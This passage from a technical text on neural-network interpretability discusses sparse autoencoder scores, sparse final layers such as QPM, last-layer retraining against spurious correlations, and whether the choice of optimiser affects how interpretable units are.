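The autoencoder's settings also greatly affect the scores. Jacquier and colleagues applied several versions of it to the same ImageNet features from one vision transformer. The version in the last row adds a penalty on strengths that the top-k step discards.

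| Sparse autoencoder | Variance explained | Mean monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 128 active units | 83.9% | 0.155 |
| 32 active units | 77.6% | 0.346 |
| 32 active units, extra penalty | 78.0% | 0.474 |

The score triples across the rows even though the network is the same in each. Comparing two networks by this score therefore requires dictionaries with the same settings, and preferably several runs each.

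### A final layer with few coefficients

All these methods try to interpret the functions. Another approach is to keep the functions and look for coefficients that are easier to read. With the hidden layers frozen, this is a convex problem, and it remains convex if we add the penalty

λ Σ_kj [ α|W_kj| + ½(1 − α)W_kj² ]

where α lies between 0 and 1. The absolute values are what set coefficients to exactly zero. Without a penalty, a function is worth using if it has any correlation with the remaining errors. With this one, W_kj stays at zero unless that correlation is large enough. If the loss is an average over N examples, the condition for zero is

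|(1/N) Σ_i (p_ik − y_ik)Φ_ij| ≤ λα

Wong and colleagues built a solver fast enough to do this for ImageNet. They found that a ResNet-50 needed only about 20 of its 2,048 features for each class to stay close to its original accuracy. They then tested how much of that accuracy came from the ten largest coefficients for each class.

| Features used | Ordinary final layer | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|
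| All | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Ten with the largest coefficients | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| All except those ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

The top ten features give an incomplete description of a class in the ordinary network, because it is almost as accurate using only the other 2,038, whereas the sparse network gets nearly all its accuracy from the top ten.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. They showed each participant pictures of five features that the final layer used for a class, with their coefficients but not the name of the class. The participant then chose which of three photographs the model would rate as most likely to belong to that class. Across 1,000 tasks per model, people were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the ordinary one, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

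Both versions had the same hidden layers, so the functions were no clearer in one than in the other. The length of the list may account for much of the difference, since five features are a quarter of a list of 20 but only about 0.2% of a list of 2,048. The test shows that people can use a short list to predict what the model will do, but it doesn't show that each item stands for one concept.

Short lists can still expose problems. The researchers examined a language model that detects toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it to stop associating the names of identity groups with toxicity, but the sparse layer showed that it now associated them with non-toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to an insult lowered its toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed the verdict to non-toxic.

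However, sparsity depends on the coordinates. In the triangle of collapsed class means, class A needs one coefficient in the original version and two after the rotation, although the predictions are the same. A short list is therefore most informative when the units are privileged coordinates.

### Retraining the functions to suit the coefficients

Twenty features per class is still a lot to keep in mind. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) allow five per class, chosen from a shared set of 50, and every coefficient is either 0 or 1. They start from an ordinary trained network and solve a discrete optimisation problem to choose the features and assign them to classes, which took about 11 hours for ImageNet. They then freeze the coefficients W and train the hidden layers to suit them, whereas refitting fixes the functions and adjusts the coefficients.

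The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. The second row uses Wong and colleagues' solver on frozen features. CHiQPM is a later version of QPM.

| Model | Features per class | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% |
| Sparse refit, frozen features | 5 | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| QPM | 5 | 74.2% | 85.1% |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 75.3% | 85.3% |

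Because the problem is convex, the solver finds the best coefficients for the existing features, but those features are not suited to working in groups of five. An earlier model that took its coefficients from the same solver and then retrained the features reached 72.7 per cent on ImageNet. Most of the recovery in accuracy therefore came from retraining the features rather than from the discrete optimisation.

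With so few coefficients, one can say exactly how the model distinguishes two classes. One QPM model represents Rottweilers and Dobermans with four shared features and one that differs between them, which responds to the head. As expected, it mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a picture that didn't show the dog's head.

Training with cross-entropy can prevent features from specialising this neatly. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.7, a similar class has 0.2999, and all others together have 0.0001. The gradient for a feature is the sum of p_k − y_k over the classes that use it. This is −0.3 for a feature used only by the correct class, but −0.3 + 0.2999 = −0.0001 for one shared by the two similar classes, which is 3,000 times smaller. Training therefore pushes the distinguishing feature to respond to anything typical of the class, such as the dog's coat as well as its head.

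Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in *CHiQPM* and add a loss term that encourages all of a class's features equally. On the bird photographs, the added term left accuracy at 85.3 per cent, reduced the share of active features from 40 to 22 per cent, and raised a score for how well features match human-labelled attributes from 3.0 to 3.8.

The main evidence that these models are interpretable comes from such automatic measures, rather than from human tests like those Wong and colleagues ran. The QPM paper also says that some features probably still respond to several concepts.

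### Refitting on balanced data

A convex refit can also show whether a network's mistakes come from its functions or its coefficients. In the Waterbirds data set, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the "wrong" background. A network can classify most of the training pictures correctly by using the background, but it then does badly on the rare combinations of bird and background.

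Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on such data in the usual way, then froze the hidden layers and fitted a new W to a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The other tasks in the table are recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where the misleading cue is gender; judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where it is a word such as "never"; and detecting toxic comments, where it is a mention of an identity group.

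| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradiction | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The hidden layers had not changed, so they must already have held the information needed for the rare groups, but the old coefficients had given too much weight to the misleading cue. The average falls because it reflects the training data, where that cue usually helps.

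In a more extreme version, every training picture had the matching background. The network's accuracy on the worst group was 38 per cent, but it rose to 94 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without pretraining.

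Because the refit finds the best coefficients, when it fails, the learned functions don't represent the feature in a way a linear classifier can use. One test paired an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, with a harder feature that defined the true label. When the cue always agreed with the label in training, the refit could still recover the harder feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was the difference between a car and a truck.

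Sometimes the last layer's coefficients are only part of the problem. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognize objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21 to 34 per cent, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81 per cent.

Refitting the last layer sometimes improves performance on the worst group even when the new data are not deliberately balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no support for their first explanation, neural collapse. They had suspected that features of the training data might collapse onto class means dominated by the common groups, and that refitting on new data, where the features had not collapsed, would be fairer. But collapse did not seem to occur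 within the usual length of training on any of four data sets.

The gains came from the balance of the new data. Refitting W on data with the same group proportions as the training set gave no improvement, so refitting alone was not enough.

Refitting does not always stop the classifier from using the misleading cue either. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. The cue is still in the features, so the new W can use it. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening the features first can make the method more robust.

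### Whether the optimiser changes interpretability

A direct test would train the same classifier with several optimisers and measure how interpretable the resulting units are, using human judgements or a score checked against them. No such test seems to have been published. The closest experiment, in Oursland's *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), involves neither a classifier nor a measure of interpretability.

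Oursland trained a single layer of 64 ReLU units on MNIST digits without their labels. The loss encouraged at least one unit to output a value near zero on each image, rewarded units whose outputs varied, and penalised correlations between units. Oursland then trained a linear probe to recognise the digits from the 64 outputs. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Learning rate | SGD, loss | SGD, probe | Adam, loss | Adam, probe |
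|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −520 | 92.2% | −745 | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | −676 | 92.6% | −999 | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | −795 | 93.6% | −1,215 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | −967 | 93.5% | −1,420 | 93.1% |

Adam reached a lower loss at every learning rate, but its best probe accuracy was no higher than SGD's. Oursland concludes that the loss can fall in ways that do not improve the features, but does not identify those ways.

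Adam's lower loss is probably due to larger outputs, which carry no more information about the digit. The loss includes minus the sum of the logarithms of the 64 output variances, so multiplying every output by c lowers it by 128 log c. The correlations stay the same, and the remaining term hardly matters as long as some unit outputs zero on each image. At the highest learning rate, Adam's loss is 453 lower than SGD's, which is the gap we would get if Adam's outputs were about 34 times larger.

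If that is right, Adam's lower loss is specific to this objective. Larger logits also reduce cross-entropy once the classes are separable, but the gain shrinks towards zero as the logits grow, whereas under this objective it does not.

The probe is also a poor measure of interpretability. A linear classifier on the raw pixels already gets about 92 per cent accuracy, which left little room for differences between the optimisers. More importantly, rotating the features would change what every unit responds to without changing the best probe accuracy. Two optimisers could therefore get the same probe accuracy even if one produced units that were much easier to understand.

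Other studies have found that optimisers affect margins, effective rank and outlier coordinates, but none of these measures whether a person can understand a unit. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, the optimiser affected which feature decided the answer. Dragutinović and colleagues found that brightening the pixel harmed networks trained with Muon or Adam less than networks trained with SGD. This difference would matter to someone who wants to know what a network relies on, but the experiment did not test whether either feature was easier to find in one network than in another.

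Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will eventually support mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what trained networks compute internally. For now, this is a research programme that does not predict which optimiser would make a classifier's units easier to interpret.
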